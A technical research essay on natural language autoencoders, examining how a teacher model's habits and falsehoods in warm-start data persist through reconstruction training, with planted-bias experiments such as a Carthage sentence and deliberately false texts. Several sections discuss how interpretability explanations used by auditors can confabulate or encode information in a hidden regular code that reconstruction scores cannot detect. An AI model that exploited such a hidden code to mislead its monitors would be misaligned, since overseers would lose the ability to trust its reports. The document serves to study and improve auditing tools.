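The amount of confabulation at the end of the warm start suggests that this mismatch matters. Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 check explanations of 1,000 unseen texts, generated before any reconstruction training, and it rated only 21 per cent of the claims as true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models. Late in training, the source text contradicted or failed to support 78 to 84 per cent of the checkable claims. Reconstruction training had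 raised this rate by at most about 11 percentage points, so roughly two thirds or more of the checkable claims must already have been contradicted or unsupported when it began.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the rate of checkable false claims in their Claude NLAs stays roughly flat during reconstruction training. They conclude that this training is less likely to directly encourage confabulation, which makes the warm start a more likely cause.

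Missing information can't explain all the false specifics, though. A verbalizer that reads activations badly would also write them, even if the activations contained the right ones. Chalnev's explainer got the first digit of many sums wrong although a linear probe could recover that digit every time. Training a probe for the detail in question can help distinguish the two problems. If the probe recovers the detail, the verbalizer needs more or better training. If several good probes fail, the teacher's text probably includes something the vector doesn't contain.

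Judging explanations against the source text wouldn't remove the mismatch. Lek and colleagues consider adding this kind of supervision to reconstruction training, but warn that it would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from activations alone. The same objection applies to the warm start, because every target comes from a model that has read the source text.

### The texts the teacher reads

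Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used mostly pretraining-like text for the warm start to guard against biases from the teacher. Given a chat transcript, a teacher asked to say what a model is thinking may attribute motives to the assistant, such as a wish to please the user or a suspicion that the conversation is a test. The researchers expect the biases from ordinary text to be "perhaps more benign".

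The reasoning is sensible, but the precaution leaves the verbalizer with few supervised examples of assistants, which are what auditors mostly want to know about. The few transcripts in the training corpus come from earlier Claude models rather than the target model. The teacher's assumptions about assistants in those few examples could strongly influence how the verbalizer later describes them.

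Reconstruction training needs no summaries, so builders can add chat data at that stage without using a teacher model to interpret it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave chat activations half the weight during reconstruction training in the NLAs they released for open models, but not in the Claude NLAs. The open-model approach seems better for anyone who plans to audit conversations.

*NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)* is a public data set with two collections. One has about 250,000 verbalizer examples, all from real chat conversations, and describes each activation under four fixed headings: context, persona, information about the user, and the model's goal. This format addresses an auditor's questions directly, but a verbalizer trained on it will tend to state a goal for every activation, even one at a comma. An auditor would need to compare the stated goals across many activations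 before drawing conclusions from any one of them. The other collection, about half chat and half web text, uses eight free-form bullets, which avoids this problem.

### The prompts that stay in use

The teacher's prompt is no longer needed after the warm start, but the verbalizer and the reconstructor each keep a fixed prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address the verbalizer as a "meticulous AI researcher" conducting an important investigation and ask it to describe the "semantic content" of the vector.

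This prompt doesn't mention prediction, thinking or a final token, so the forecasts and the closing remarks on the last token must come from training. The role of a researcher could conceivably encourage an investigator's tone, but the prompt is the same for every activation, so it can't explain why one explanation mentions deception and another doesn't.

The reconstructor's prompt introduces the explanation with the words "Summary of the following text" and ends with a tag that would open a summary. AlexWortega notes that anyone running the NLA must use both prompts exactly as they were in training. A user who rewrites the verbalizer's prompt to ask about something else is giving it an input it wasn't trained on, and would do better to train an oracle.

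### Other teachers

Later projects have mostly kept the request for predictive features while shortening the answers and changing the teacher.

| Project | Target model | Teacher | What the teacher writes | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4–5 features, up to 200 words | Mostly pretraining-like |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet | 2–3 features of 10–20 words | Web pages |
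| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–3 features | Web pages |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Summaries | Web pages |
| AlexWortega | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek V3 or Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2–3 features, about 80 words | Web pages |

Shorter answers leave less room for padding, but the item on the final token then makes up a third or a half of the explanation. Zhang and Turner also deliberately changed the prompt, and even told Claude to write falsehoods. They used the same teacher throughout, so these experiments test the instructions and not the choice of model.

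AlexWortega comes closest to comparing teachers directly. The NLA had an FVE of 0.35 after a warm start on summaries by DeepSeek V3, but only 0.05 after one on summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5. However, DeepSeek summarized 9,000 documents and Haiku only 3,000. When AlexWortega gave the reconstructors the teachers' own summaries instead of the verbalizers' explanations, the scores were much closer, at 0.46 and 0.36. Most of the difference therefore arose in the verbalizer. In the Haiku run, it may have had too few examples to learn from, so these numbers are no reason to prefer DeepSeek.

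Lek and colleagues scored Anthropic's released NLAs alongside their own, which allows a looser comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B, the source text contradicted or failed to support 93 per cent of the claims by the released NLA and 84 per cent of those by the version with a Qwen teacher. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 83 and 78 per cent. In each pair, a separate model could classify the source texts about equally well from either NLA's explanations. However, the released NLAs had also trained on chat data, and Lek and colleagues picked their own checkpoints by how useful the explanations were, so the lower rates may have nothing to do with the teacher. The comparison still suggests that a builder can use a fairly small open model as the teacher without making the explanations much less informative.

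None of these projects changes the teacher while keeping the documents, token positions and prompt the same. Such a comparison would be inexpensive, since AlexWortega spent about $22 on DeepSeek's summaries for some 44,600 activations.

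## Working out which habits later training should remove

The verbalizer picks up its teacher's habits during the warm start, and reconstruction training may then weaken, preserve or strengthen them. To estimate which is likely before running that training, a builder needs to measure how strongly the warm-started verbalizer prefers the habitual wording and how much a different wording would improve the reconstruction.

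### How far a reward can move the odds

Reconstruction training maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. Suppose for now that the reconstructor stays fixed, so that each explanation z of an activation h has a fixed reward r(h, z). The best possible verbalizer is then

V*(z | h) = V₀(z | h) · exp(r(h, z)/β) / Z(h)

where V₀ is the verbalizer at the end of the warm start, exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z(h) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and put the result into the training objective, which becomes

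β log Z(h) − β · KL(V(· | h) ‖ V*(· | h))

The first term doesn't depend on V. KL is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when V equals V*. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls V* the "reward-tilted reference". Each explanation starts with its warm-start probability, and the reward scales that probability up or down.

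For two explanations a and b of the same activation, Z(h) cancels:

V*(a | h) / V*(b | h) = V₀(a | h) / V₀(b | h) · exp((r(h, a) − r(h, b))/β)

If a and b have the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds remain the same as after the warm start. In the earlier example, where the activation doesn't contain the university's name, "Cornell" and "Berkeley" will on average lead to equally good reconstructions, so training won't favor the correct name.

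A hypothetical example shows how much extra reward it takes to overturn a habit. Suppose that after the warm start a false wording is 99 times as likely as the true one, and β is 0.01. If the true wording earns 0.02 more reward, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and the false wording is still about 13 times as likely. If it earns 0.05 more, the factor is exp(5), about 148, and the true wording becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the false one.

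The next table repeats the calculation for β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Thinking Machines, which runs a service for training language models, describes these values in its documentation as light, moderate and strong.

| Reward advantage of the true wording | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 for false | 99 to 1 for false | 99 to 1 for false |
| 0.02 | 13 to 1 for false | 66 to 1 for false | 81 to 1 for false |
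| 0.05 | 3 to 2 for true | 36 to 1 for false | 60 to 1 for false |
| 0.1 | 222 to 1 for true | 13 to 1 for false | 36 to 1 for false |

Labels like "light" mean little without the scale of the reward, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. The two wordings are equally likely when the reward advantage equals β times the natural logarithm of the warm-start odds, which here is 0.01 × ln 99, or 0.046. If guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.5, this advantage is about 0.09 in FVE. Few single phrases are likely to add that much when a whole explanation reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

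A builder can measure both numbers as soon as the warm start is finished. The builder writes a second version of an explanation that differs from the first only in the wording of interest, and computes the probability of each under the verbalizer. They then run both versions through the reconstructor and compare the errors. The differences will be noisy for any one activation, so the comparison needs a few hundred activations.

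### Why GRPO runs don't match these numbers

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with large groups this amounts to replacing β with βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If σ were 0.05, a β of 0.01 would act like 0.0005, and the advantage needed to overturn the 99-to-1 habit would fall from 0.046 to roughly 0.002. This is approximate because GRPO's penalty also behaves like KL with its two distributions swapped, so the exponential formula no longer holds exactly.

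Their simplest case, with only two possible explanations and groups of two, is more extreme because GRPO responds only to which explanation is better, not to how much better it is. In the example above, their formula gives the true wording a final probability of about 99 per cent whether its advantage is 0.02 or 0.0002. The exponential formula left it at 7 per cent with an advantage of 0.02. But real explanations differ in many ways at once, and the other differences can easily obscure a tiny advantage for one phrase.

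In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, outputs that earn equal rewards still keep the relative odds they had after the warm start. GRPO makes it easier for the model to drop a habit that lowers reward, but doesn't train the model out of a habit that has no effect on reward.

Thinking Machines deliberately leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which brings training closer to the exponential formula. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, used a logarithmic reward, which magnifies small improvements. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, reducing the error from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the reward by 0.105 instead of 0.02. Without normalization and with β at 0.01, the true wording would then win by about 380 to 1. To predict the result, a builder therefore needs to know how the code transforms and normalizes the reward, as well as the value of β.

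### Length, sampling and what the reconstructor has learned

Explanations have a maximum length, which was 150 tokens in Zhang and Turner's experiments. A 12-token sentence that never changes takes up 8 per cent of that space. Deleting it improves the reconstruction little unless the freed tokens are used to describe the activation. The limit therefore discourages empty words only in explanations that come close to it.

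Some evidence suggests that a length limit leaves a lot of padding in place. *NLA explanations can be shortened* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B whose reward included a small length penalty for every token. A penalty of 0.001 per token made explanations 28 per cent shorter and hardly changed the FVE. A penalty of 0.002 made them about 40 per cent shorter and lowered the FVE by 0.015. Part of the reduction came from terser phrasing, so not all of the missing text was useless, but a good deal of an ordinary explanation may be there only because the KL penalty discourages removing it.

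Sampling sets another limit, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Bazzani and Mossing used groups of eight. If the verbalizer writes the false wording 99 times in 100, about 92 per cent of groups contain no example of the true wording, so GRPO can't compare the two. The other 8 per cent may be enough for it to learn the true wording. If the true wording instead has a probability of one in a hundred million, the formula would still favour it given a high enough reward, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability. But a run like theirs generates about a million explanations at most, so it would almost certainly never sample that wording.

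Someone who reads twenty samples from the warm-started verbalizer can't tell these two cases apart, because all twenty statements will probably be false in both. Directly computing the probability of the true wording distinguishes them.

The reward also depends on what the reconstructor learns from the teacher's texts before reconstruction training begins. If a teacher describes every text about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa, the reconstructor can learn to turn the word "cats" into a dog activation. For a text about dogs, the correct word "dogs" would then produce a cat activation and earn a lower reward than "cats".

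Further training of the reconstructor wouldn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the verbalizer follows the habit 99 times in 100 and the two kinds of text are equally common. Then 99 of every 100 explanations that mention dogs come from texts about cats, so the reconstructor does best by continuing to treat "dogs" as meaning cats. The main influence against this is that the reconstructor began as a copy of the target model, in which "dogs" already had its normal meaning, and a short warm start might not completely override that.

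### Predictions for four kinds of habit

Zhang and Turner deliberately planted several habits in the teacher's texts, so readers can check most of the following predictions against experiments.

A constant sentence should disappear if explanations are near the length limit and GRPO normalizes the rewards. It gives the reconstructor no information, so almost any description of the activation is a better use of the space. It is also easy to drop, because the verbalizer either starts it or skips it at one point in the text, and a change there carries over to every activation. With a β of 0.01, the exponential formula alone would predict that the sentence stays. If the warm-started verbalizer includes it 999 times in 1,000, leaving it out must raise the reward by 0.069 before the formula favors omitting it, which is probably more than a dozen tokens can add. With the effective β of 0.0005 from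 the GRPO example, a gain of about 0.0035 would be enough. The sentence could therefore survive under a strong penalty and a generous length limit.

Later training should mostly remove a decorative tone that takes extra words. For example, comparing an unfinished list to a fleet leaving harbour uses more tokens than saying the list is unfinished. Such metaphors may disappear more slowly than a sentence repeated in every explanation, because they vary each time. A tone that consists only of word choice should stay. "Requires a noun" and "suggests a noun" are equally long and probably lead to equally good reconstructions, so the verbalizer should keep whichever the teacher used more often.

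A format that carries information should persist. When the last snippet always describes the final token, the reconstructor learns to rely on that position, and an explanation laid out differently will probably receive a lower reward at first, even if it contains the same facts. Changing the whole layout also incurs a larger penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that GRPO sums its penalty over tokens, which favours changes confined to a short stretch of text. Suppose an explanation has five bolded headings and the verbalizer would omit each one, independently, with a probability of 1 per cent. With β at 0.01, the exponential formula requires a reward gain of 0.05 to make omitting one heading as likely as keeping it, and 0.23 for all five. The gain needed for all five may be smaller in practice, since a verbalizer that omits the first heading will probably omit the rest. Training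 should change what the snippets contain well before it changes how many there are.

False statements that vary systematically with the input should also persist, and they are the most worrying of the four. The warm start favours them and the reconstructor has learned to decode them, so replacing them with true statements may not raise the reward and may even lower it. The FVE can then rise a lot while the number of true statements barely changes.

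True statements do have an advantage where the false ones blur a distinction. If the teacher describes texts about dogs and texts about horses as being about cats, the reconstructor can't work out from the word "cats" which animal a text is about. The word "dogs" would identify the animal, provided the reconstructor still interprets it normally, so some true statements should appear. Falsehoods chosen at random carry no information about the activation, so training should replace them, as it would a constant sentence, with something informative, whether or not it is true.

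### Assumptions that could fail

The exponential formula assumes a fixed reconstructor, but both halves of an NLA normally train together. The reconstructor then gets more practice on the more common wording, which may raise that wording's reward and make it more common still. Two wordings that start with equal rewards could therefore end up with different ones. The effect may be small, at least for length. The Qwen3-8B runs with a per-token penalty accidentally left the reconstructor fixed, and two reruns that trained it gave similar results.

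Equally rewarded habits may also fail to keep their original proportions when the KL penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single kind of output, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning. If that is right, a harmless 99-to-1 preference could become absolute during training. Even a penalty that works perfectly preserves the original imbalance. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with equal rewards or a weak penalty, training's target distribution itself tends to be concentrated.

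A stronger penalty can also reduce performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of six penalty strengths on a small Qwen model. In a planning task, the strongest setting, 0.3, preserved the variety of the model's original solutions. In a task called MathIR, the same setting reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a method that replays earlier solutions. A builder who raises β to keep explanations readable may also prevent the verbalizer from learning to read activations better.

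Training runs can also end long before they reach the optimum. Lambert cites evidence that when a model learns from its own samples, it tends to find solutions close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Habits would then last longer than the formulas predict, especially in runs of a few hundred steps.

The same pressure can also remove good habits. Suppose the teacher regularly mentions when a text was written, and the verbalizer learns to do so correctly. If the period contributes little to the reconstruction, training may replace it with something that contributes more. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this as one reason their NLAs became worse at revealing a book's historical period late in training, while the reconstruction reward was still improving.

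## Planting a known bias and measuring whether it survives

In an ordinary NLA, it is hard to tell which phrases come from the teacher, because the teacher's habits often match the contents of the activation. For example, a formal passage leads the teacher to comment on its formal tone, and probably leaves traces of formality in the activation too. In July 2026, Zhang and Turner avoided this problem by giving the teacher habits that nobody would expect to find in the target model. They then trained an NLA on the altered texts and measured how much of each habit remained.

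They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released. Each main run made one pass over the data for the verbalizer's warm start, one for the reconstructor's, and one for reconstruction training, which took about 780 iterations. Their only large change to the released settings was using 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000. Between runs, they changed only what Claude wrote about the documents.

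The control run used Claude's normal texts and reached an FVE of 0.70. Anthropic had reached 0.75 with the full 100,000 documents, and Zhang and Turner attribute the difference to the amount of data.

### Two habits that disappeared

For the first test, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every text by Claude. Cato the Elder, a Roman senator, is said to have ended his speeches this way. They chose it partly as a joke, but also because Qwen almost certainly has no such opinion. If the finished verbalizer had kept the sentence, a reader could have mistaken Claude's words for Qwen's opinion.

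After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations. Within 100 iterations of reconstruction training, about an eighth of the run, it had stopped. This matches the prediction for a constant sentence under the 150-token limit, and Zhang and Turner give the same explanation.

The sentence's position at the end of each explanation may also have helped GRPO remove it. In a later test, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for 80 to 100 words, or roughly 110 to 150 tokens. If the texts in this run were about as long, some explanations would have reached the token limit before the final sentence, giving GRPO plenty of examples without it to compare with the rest. A useless sentence at the start of every explanation might last longer.

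The second habit was harder to remove. Zhang and Turner told Claude to fill its descriptions with a love of Carthage and to make it difficult to take out. Claude used metaphors, comparing the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks" and writing that the style of a trade journal echoed the city's mastery of commerce.

The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9 per cent by iteration 100 and 0.6 per cent by iteration 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations contained the name, neither admiringly, and one of those referred to Carthage College. Zhang and Turner suspect that the metaphors were too wordy, which fits the prediction for a decorative tone.

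These figures count only mentions of a name, so they would miss a verbalizer that stopped writing "Carthage" but still used words like "legendary" and "mastery" more often than the control does. The experiment is good evidence that training removes a conspicuous theme that takes up tokens, but it provides little evidence about tone. An auditor is more likely to be misled by a slight tendency to describe the target model as cautious or suspicious, which may add no words.

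### A warm start on false statements

In the third test, Claude had to identify the features that matter for prediction and then, instead of stating them, "state some nonsense that's related to the features but 100 ...". For a document advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required exactly four materials, including scissors and plastic.

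Claude didn't manage to make everything false. It correctly described the style of a page about a thesaurus of Beethoven terms as library cataloguing. It also nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when it then said something false about it. For example, the arpilleras text stops at "wheat", and Claude named that word before inventing a list of seven grains that had to continue with "barley".

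After the warm start, the false-start NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the control. Zhang and Turner give these figures when discussing how well the reconstructor learned from Claude's texts, so the figures probably measure reconstruction from those texts and not from the verbalizer's own explanations. A later baseline run supports this, since its FVE from activation to explanation and back was only 0.35 after the warm start. The false-start NLA therefore probably began reconstruction training well below 0.33. It finished at 0.68, close to the control's 0.70.

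Zhang and Turner repeated their check on 1,000 unseen texts at several checkpoints of both runs to see whether the verbalizer had learned to produce true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim against the text from 0 to 1, with partial credit. It scored nonsense as 0 and skipped claims it couldn't check. Zhang and Turner call a claim that passes "plausible", because agreement with the text doesn't prove that the claim describes what Qwen computed. We call such claims "supported".

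| Warm start | Supported claims before reconstruction training | Supported claims at the end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal texts | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Claude's false texts | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Reconstruction training made the false-start NLA slightly more truthful, though not steadily. The gap in supported claims between the two NLAs shrank from about 21 percentage points to about 7, almost entirely because the control got worse. At the end of training, supported claims were still about eleven times as common in the control, even though the two NLAs had nearly the same FVE.

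Zhang and Turner print both NLAs' explanations of one test passage. The passage recommends following a set on a training machine with an exercise called Manual Resistance, and it ends mid-word at "with a manual exer".

| | Control | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing" about equipment for elderly or disabled people | A book on designing exercise programmes for rehabilitation |
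| Words put in quotation marks | A sentence on combining lower-body and upper-body work, ending in "requiring a lengthy exer" | "include a general exer" |
| The ending | "exer" is cut off and probably continues as "exercise routine" | "exer" is cut off and needs a word like "routine" |

Neither quotation is in the passage. Both explanations have roughly the right subject and exactly the right final token. Zhang and Claude Opus 4.8 would each pick the control's explanation as more likely, since the passage reads a little like marketing and describes a combined routine. But the difference is small, and a reader who saw only the second explanation would have no obvious reason to think the explainer that produced it had been trained on falsehoods.

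### How far the result can be trusted

The 0.7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with this example. The false-start explanation correctly says that "exer" is an unfinished word. If an explanation contains five claims and one is right, it should score 20 per cent. For the average to be as low as 0.7 per cent, only about one explanation in thirty could score that high. The printed example may be unusual, or Opus 4.8 may often have treated a whole sentence as one claim, because its instructions suggested one or two claims per sentence. A correct final token in the same sentence as an invented quotation might then have received no credit.

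The scores may therefore understate how much correct information both NLAs' explanations contain. Denamganaï also notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that Zhang and Turner don't address whether a language model is a valid judge of these claims. The elevenfold difference is more trustworthy than either percentage because the same judge scored both NLAs, but it could still be wrong if the judge penalizes one NLA's writing style more than the other's.

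The control itself was inaccurate, with only 7.6 per cent of its claims supported. For Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were supported, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for other details. Zhang and Turner's smaller data set is probably not the main reason for the control's low accuracy, because Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did no better when Lek and colleagues tested it, though they used a different judge. They found about 24 per cent of claims supported for the released NLAs of two larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The control's accuracy therefore seems normal for Qwen2.5-7B, but a more capable verbalizer might recover better from a biased initialization.

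Zhang and Turner point out that the Opus 4.6 NLA has a lower FVE than theirs, 0.61 against 0.70, although its claims are more often right. This is weaker evidence than their own experiment that FVE and truth can diverge, because activations from different models may not be equally easy to reconstruct. The comparison in their experiment, between 0.68 and 0.70, uses the same target model, documents and training procedure.

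The experiment shows that reconstruction training won't reliably repair a bad warm start, at least for this model and this amount of training, so the teacher's accuracy is worth checking before an expensive run. It doesn't show that an NLA can reconstruct activations from entirely false text, because Claude kept giving the correct ending and often the correct subject. For example, the text about Portuguese fishing villages still contains the word "arpilleras".

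The result still depends on a single false-start run, because later papers that discuss the experiment have rerun the ordinary recipe or examined released NLAs instead of planting their own biases.

### Two explanations for the high FVE

One of Zhang and Turner's two hypotheses is that a few true fragments are enough to reconstruct the activation fairly well. The final token is the obvious candidate for such a fragment, since the false-start NLA had learned to give it correctly. The NLA they trained only on Claude's last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67 in just 540 iterations.

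This is decent evidence that the paragraphs on theme and genre aren't needed at the start. But a paragraph about the final token can contain a lot of context. For one text ending in "the", Claude wrote that the word opens the phrase "21 of the ___" and calls for a type of shop or a ranking. Reconstruction training may have added more context, so the run doesn't show that the final token alone accounts for the 0.67.

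The false-start run suggests it isn't. Claude's false texts nearly always quoted the right ending, yet the reconstructor reached only 0.33 with them. The reconstructor may have needed more training. If not, the explanations at the end of training must have contained useful information that Claude's false texts lacked.

The other hypothesis is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor can learn. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model told to prefer a certain animal also picks slightly different numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the preference. Claude might likewise make up different falsehoods for different texts, and an NLA trained on them could recover properties of the original text from them.

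An NLA needs nothing that subtle, though. Zhang and Turner prompted for nonsense related to the real features, so text and falsehood were connected from the outset. The reconstructor could learn this connection directly during the warm start, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats.

One of their results fits this hypothesis. At the end of its warm start, the verbalizer's loss was 1.43 on the false texts and 1.39 on the normal ones, a difference that Zhang and Turner can't explain. The loss measures how badly the verbalizer predicts Claude's next token, so the false texts were almost as predictable as the normal ones. However, much of that predictability could come from stock phrases. Measuring the loss again with each text paired with the wrong activation would show how much of the predictability depends on the activation.

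Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a regular code. Let σ be a rule that replaces every possible explanation with a different one, never giving two explanations the same replacement. Suppose a second verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever the first would write z, and a second reconstructor R′ reverses the replacement before doing what R does. Then

R′(σ(z)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

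Every reconstruction is the same as before, even if σ has turned each true explanation into a false one. The proof shows that such a pair could exist, but not that training would produce it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers evidence for both hypotheses. In small NLAs trained on synthetic stories and market listings, where the true content was known exactly, all five standard runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. But in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, altering a specific claim detectably affected the reconstruction only about 2 per cent of the time. Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it.

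The released NLA thus seems to depend mostly on the general subject, and the false-start NLA may too. "A book on exercise" is a false description of a blog post about exercise, but the word "exercise" is still informative. This would explain, without assuming any hidden code, how the FVE rose so much while the share of supported claims hardly changed.

A test that takes fairly little extra work could help decide between the hypotheses, because the control run already produced a reconstructor that never trained on the false texts. If it can rebuild activations well from the false-start NLA's explanations, the ordinary meaning of the words is enough for reconstruction. If its FVE is much lower than that of the false-start NLA's own reconstructor, the false-start pair has probably learned a code of its own.

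### A warm start on quotation

A follow-up in the online discussion of Zhang and Turner's article tried a warm start without descriptions, in which the verbalizer had to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the text. Given the exact tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81, but the verbalizer was bad at producing them, and the full round trip scored only 0.19. After reconstruction training, the round trip scored 0.67.

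The finished verbalizer imitated its source texts instead of describing them. In one text, a web development company warned a public television network that another company was cheating the network. The verbalizer's explanation was a passage about finding a reliable web developer after dealing with bad ones. It included an invented person called Crystal and ended on the same word as the original. For a speech from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, the verbalizer wrote an old-fashioned discussion of friendship, which matched the tone but not the theme.

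Chalnev suspected that reconstruction training makes an explainer better at whatever kind of text it starts out writing. This run supports that suspicion, though it was a quick experiment. It also means a builder can choose either descriptions or imitations without losing much FVE, so the choice should depend on what readers need. An imitation conveys tone well, but it doesn't show which details are invented.

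### Planting habits in another explainer

The builder of a new explainer can run the same kind of test before relying on it. The planted habits should be easy to count and similar to the ones that would do the most damage.

| Habit | How to plant it | What to count | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Put it at the start of half the texts and at the end of the others | Explanations that contain it, by position | Disappears, perhaps later at the start |
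| Attitude | Rewrite the normal texts to admire something the documents rarely mention | The name, and separately the admiring words | The name disappears, but the tone may stay |
| Claim about the target model | In texts about recipes, add that the model suspects a test | How often it appears for recipes and for other texts | Uncertain, since it helps identify recipes |
| Regular swap | Describe recipes as sports reports, and sports reports as recipes | Recipes described as sports reports | Mostly stays |
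| Random falsehood | Give each text a wrong subject, chosen at random | Explanations with the true subject | The wrong subjects disappear, but true ones may not replace them |

The last two rows would separate effects that Zhang and Turner's false texts combine. The reconstructor can decode information from a regular swap but not from a random falsehood, so comparing them tests the second hypothesis directly. A simple classifier can count both, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement of hundreds of varied claims.

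The claim that the model suspects a test is the closest to what auditors care about. If the verbalizer still produces this claim for recipes at the end of training, a builder has reason to be wary of similar statements from an NLA whose teacher saw many chat transcripts.

The control run needs the same documents, token positions, teacher and settings. Editing the control's texts is also a better way to plant a habit than asking the teacher for new ones. Zhang and Turner did this for the fixed sentence, but in the other two tests Claude wrote new texts under a different prompt, which may have changed more than the intended habit. For instance, many of its Carthage metaphors were forced or made no sense, so those texts were probably also worse descriptions.

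Lek and colleagues use separate documents for each stage of training: a quarter for the verbalizer's warm start, a quarter for the reconstructor's and half for reconstruction training. A builder can therefore plant the swap only in the verbalizer's texts and give the reconstructor normal ones. If training corrects the swap in this setup, but not when both the verbalizer and the reconstructor learned it, then the swap persists because the reconstructor has learned to decode it. In that case, removing the swap from the reconstructor's texts may be enough to fix the problem.

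Before reconstruction training begins, the builder should record how often each habit appears and the probability the verbalizer assigns to the wording with and without it. Early checkpoints are the most useful, because both Carthage habits had mostly disappeared by iteration 100. In a run of similar length, measurements at iterations 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 and at the end would show much more of the decline than evenly spaced ones. At each checkpoint, the builder should measure the FVE, the length of the explanations, the share of explanations that reach the token limit and the share of claims that are supported, all on documents not used in any stage of training.

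A thousand explanations per checkpoint are enough for most habits. If none of them contains the habit, its true rate is almost certainly below 0.3 per cent. The control's rate matters too, because words like "Carthage" occasionally turn up for ordinary reasons.

The builder should test the judge separately. The judge should give high scores to the teacher's normal texts and low scores to the false ones, and the builder can add one known truth and one known falsehood to each explanation to check that the judge tells them apart. Denamganaï ran a similar check on a judge that had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list. A made-up word, "zorblax", appeared in both the true account and the evidence, and the judge ranked the true account above 98 per cent of the others. Scoring explanations against the wrong texts also shows how many claims are vague enough to be right by luck.

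Interpreting small differences in FVE requires repeated runs. Zhang and Turner's results of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67 may differ only by chance, and the follow-up's author raises this possibility about the 0.67 from the quotation run. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs from different random seeds and tested a change to the training by comparing each NLA with its own earlier checkpoint. A builder who can't run everything three times should repeat the control first, because the spread in its results shows which of the other differences are large enough to interpret.

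## Comparing explanations before and after reconstruction training

Most NLAs have no planted habits to count, but every warm-started NLA has a checkpoint from the end of its warm start. An auditor who finds a claim in the finished NLA's explanations can run this earlier checkpoint on the same activations. If the earlier verbalizer makes the claim just as often, reconstruction training contributed nothing to the finding. The claim may still be right, since the warm start teaches the verbalizer to read activations to some extent, but a high final FVE is not evidence for it.

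Where a phrase appears is more informative than how often it appears. Suppose that after reconstruction training, an NLA mentions a test for 30 per cent of activations from benchmarks and 10 per cent of those from ordinary conversations. If the rates after the warm start were 22 and 2 per cent, reconstruction training raised both equally and left the gap unchanged. If both rates were 10 per cent, reconstruction training created the whole gap, and a general habit of mentioning tests can't explain it. The phrase could still reflect some other feature of benchmarks, such as their layout.

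Outsiders can compare explanations from before and after reconstruction training only if builders release early checkpoints. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* includes checkpoints from throughout a run, along with the reconstructor and the model the checkpoints attach to. The FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps, but ceselder guesses that the step-300 checkpoint is the most useful.

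*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a smaller experiment on the same target model, which tested whether a higher FVE helps readers. Ten language-model judges compared explanations from before and after reconstruction training. Training raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but the judges preferred the later explanations only 54.5 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 45.2 to 63.5 per cent. After training, about 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations had no support in the input. This run ended with a lower FVE than ceselder's started with, so it is weak evidence about well-trained NLAs.

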